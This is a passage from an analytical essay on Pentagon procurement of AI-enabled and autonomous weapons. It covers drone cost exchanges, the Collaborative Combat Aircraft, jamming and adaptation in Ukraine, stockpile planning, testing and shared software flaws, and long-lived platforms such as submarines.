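The department claims that the systems have turned the cost exchange "firmly in favor of the United States". Whether that is true depends on how many interceptors each target takes, which delivery figures don't show. If an enemy drone costs $35,000 and an interceptor costs $20,000, the defender spends less than the attacker when one interceptor is enough, but more when it takes two.

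Hegseth now wants $50 billion to mass-produce autonomous systems, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). That is 64 times the cost of the Central Command deliveries. Buying small and replacing often is a hedge partly because each purchase is small, so spending the whole sum on one generation of drones would give up much of the advantage. The Pentagon would preserve more of the hedge by spreading the money over several generations and spending some of it on factories that can change models.

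In December 2025 the Pentagon announced a plan to buy small attack drones in rounds, with testing between purchases. It would start with 30,000 drones at about $5,000 each from 12 companies and end with 150,000 at about $2,300 each from five. Dropping more than half the suppliers closely matches Danzig's fifth strategy. The risk is that the tests favour drones that perform best on an American range rather than in combat.

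### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft is an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force wants it mainly for a possible war with China in the Pacific, where it expects to have too few fighters and to lose many of them. In 2023 the service's planning figure was 1,000 aircraft, two for each of 200 future fighters and 300 F-35s. Officials expected each to cost between a quarter and a third as much as an F-35, or roughly $25 million to $30 million.

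In April 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build competing designs, and both had flown by the end of October 2025, which is quick for a jet. The service bought the aircraft and their mission software separately, so it can replace one without the other and choose the software after the airframe, as Danzig recommends.

The programme assumes that one pilot can direct two or more uncrewed jets while flying a fighter, and that the jets can still do something useful if the radio link fails. Two successful first flights don't test either assumption. The hypothetical mixed force failed badly when the enemy jammed its radios.

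At this price, commanders may also be unwilling to risk these aircraft. If a $27 million jet has a 5% chance of being lost on each mission, it flies 20 missions on average, and each mission costs $1.35 million in lost aircraft. If the chance is 25%, it flies four missions at $6.75 million each, and a cruise missile would often be cheaper. Planners who expect to lose many of these aircraft need a lower price, but giving the aircraft better defences so that more survive will raise the price.

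### How fast weapons stop working

Ukraine provides the best public evidence on the pace of change. Daniel Patt, a researcher at the Hudson Institute, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% six weeks later, after the Russians had adapted their jamming. At roughly $100,000 a shell, the cost per hit rose from about $143,000 to $1.7 million. Patt estimated that a new weapon is at its best for only about two weeks.

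AI can restore some of the accuracy that drones lose to jamming. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that drones that guide themselves over the last stretch hit 70% to 80% of the time, against 10% to 20% for drones that depend on a pilot's radio link. At those rates, a unit would need fewer than two drones per hit instead of five to ten. The estimates are for favourable uses of the technology, not averages for the whole front, and the enemy can adapt to self-guiding drones too.

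The other answer to jamming, which needed no AI, was to control the drone through a long fibre-optic cable trailing behind it, because a radio jammer can't interrupt a signal in a cable. Russian units began flying these drones in 2024, and Ukrainian units copied them. A capability requirement for a drone that still works under jamming would have allowed either solution, whereas a requirement for "AI guidance", based on a forecast of the technology, would have excluded the cable.

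Defence purchasing is too slow to keep up with a six-week cycle. In September 2024 the Pentagon announced that Replicator's second phase would defend against small drones, and it planned to request the money in its 2026 budget (Albon, 2024, *Small-drone defense is next in Pentagon's Replicator buying push*). That budget year began in October 2025, by which time an enemy on Excalibur's timetable could have adapted eight times.

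Forces therefore have to make most changes after the equipment arrives. Danzig wanted the military to plan for this, citing soldiers who welded extra armour onto their vehicles in Iraq and tank crews in Normandy who fitted cutters to get through hedges. He also praised a DARPA project to build jammers that would learn to counter new radio signals in the field, without waiting for a laboratory. A drone unit would do the equivalent by changing its own software. Hegseth's rule that new AI models should reach the forces within 30 days of release applies the same idea at a higher level, but 30 days is longer than Patt's two weeks.

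The war with Iran offers less evidence on speed. The more than 13,000 American strikes show that a large military can use AI to help with targeting on that scale, but not how quickly the tools changed or how many of the targets the military would have found without them. About 94% of the systems delivered were defences against drones, which is the clearest sign of what the region's commanders needed.

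### Lessons from the wrong war

According to an Army officer quoted by Danzig, the US Army studied the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, rewrote its doctrine for fighting the Soviet Union, and then bought the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and three other major weapons to suit that doctrine. The equipment worked very well against Iraq's army in 1991. But in Iraq after 2003, the tank burned more fuel than the Army could easily deliver, and armoured personnel carriers were vulnerable to roadside bombs.

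Some lessons from the war in Ukraine should hold against any competent opponent. Enemies will find countermeasures within weeks, so a force needs a way to change its equipment during the war. It will also use up weapons much faster than peacetime planners expect.

Hit rates and drone types from Ukraine and the war with Iran are a poor guide to a war with China over Taiwan. Small drones in Ukraine mostly fly 10 or 20 km from a fairly stable front, while a fleet heading for Taiwan would be at least 130 km from the Chinese coast when it arrived, and American aircraft would come from much farther away. Iran could not attack distant American bases or satellites as China could. China also makes most of the world's small drones, so it might outproduce the United States every month, whereas Ukraine outproduces Russia only in some months.

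A planner can sort these lessons by asking which depend on distance, control of the air, or who has more factories. The lessons that depend on these conditions belong in a scenario, with the numbers changed.

### Old stock, new crews

Buying early can leave a country with obsolete drones. Suppose it wants 100,000 drones at $5,000 each, and each is useful for two years. Keeping the full stock up to date costs $250 million a year. The country could instead keep 10,000, which costs $25 million a year, and pay for a production line that can make 15,000 a month. After six months of war it would have 100,000 drones, all of them current models. This is the better choice if the line costs less than $225 million a year to keep ready and the war is long. In a 30-day war, the country would have only 25,000 drones.

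The choice depends on how long the war lasts, so planners would again have to rely on a scenario, which Danzig hoped they would do less. Somebody would also have to be in charge of the stockpile. *The military lacks an 'overarching plan' to improve munition stockpiles* (Lawrence, 2026) reports GAO's finding that the Pentagon has no such plan, partly because nobody is responsible for making one. Officials largely accepted GAO's recommendations. The Pentagon will find it harder to plan stocks of drones than of ordinary missiles, which keep their value for years.

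Matthews warned in 2004 about the lifetime cost of fielding many versions of a weapon in small numbers. A force that replaces a fifth of its drones with a new version every year will have five versions in service at once, each with its own batteries, spare parts, software and crew training. JCIDS at least made officials consider training and organisation before they asked for new equipment, and the new process doesn't guarantee that they will. However, units can't write doctrine for a weapon they have never used, and early fielding solves that problem if they get time to practise.

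### Testing and common faults

Cheap drones are easier to test than expensive ones. If engineers need about 300 trials to show a failure rate below 1%, they can destroy a $5,000 drone in each trial for a total of $1.5 million. With a $27 million jet, they have to test without crashing, so they take fewer risks in each trial and have fewer chances to learn how the jet fails.

Thousands of copies of the same software can also fail together. If 10,000 drones each have an independent 10% chance of failing, a commander can plan on losing about 1,000. If there is a 10% chance that one hidden flaw stops them all, the average loss is the same, but one time in ten the commander has no working drones. An enemy who finds the flaw will try to trigger it when the drones are needed most.

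Buying competing designs, as Danzig proposes, partly reduces the risk that one flaw disables a whole drone fleet. If two suppliers each provide half the drones, and each design has an independent 10% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance of losing the whole fleet falls from 10% to 1%, while the chance of losing exactly half is 18%. The protection is weaker if both suppliers build on the same AI model, so a defence ministry should check for this before treating the two risks as independent.

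### What still takes decades

Danzig notes that about 80% of what the Pentagon buys is already consumable or short-lived. His argument is about the rest, the ships, aircraft and vehicles that the services plan to keep for more than 20 years. Some of these could become cheaper and shorter-lived as uncrewed versions improve, but others, such as nuclear-powered submarines, can't. Nobody can build those submarines in small batches every two years, and a country can't go without them while it waits to see how AI develops.

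A defence buyer can treat the parts of a platform separately. The US Navy has repeatedly upgraded the acoustic equipment on its submarines, a practice that the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, singled out as path-breaking. The same boat can carry new sonar software every year and new uncrewed vehicles every few years. Planners who buy a hull with spare space, electrical power and cooling can choose that software and those vehicles later.

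Engineers fix a submarine's hull size and reactor design early, and these strongly affect how quiet it is. If AI makes submarines easy to find, quietness is what will matter, and later upgrades won't change it much. Planners have already had to make these design choices for the Columbia class.
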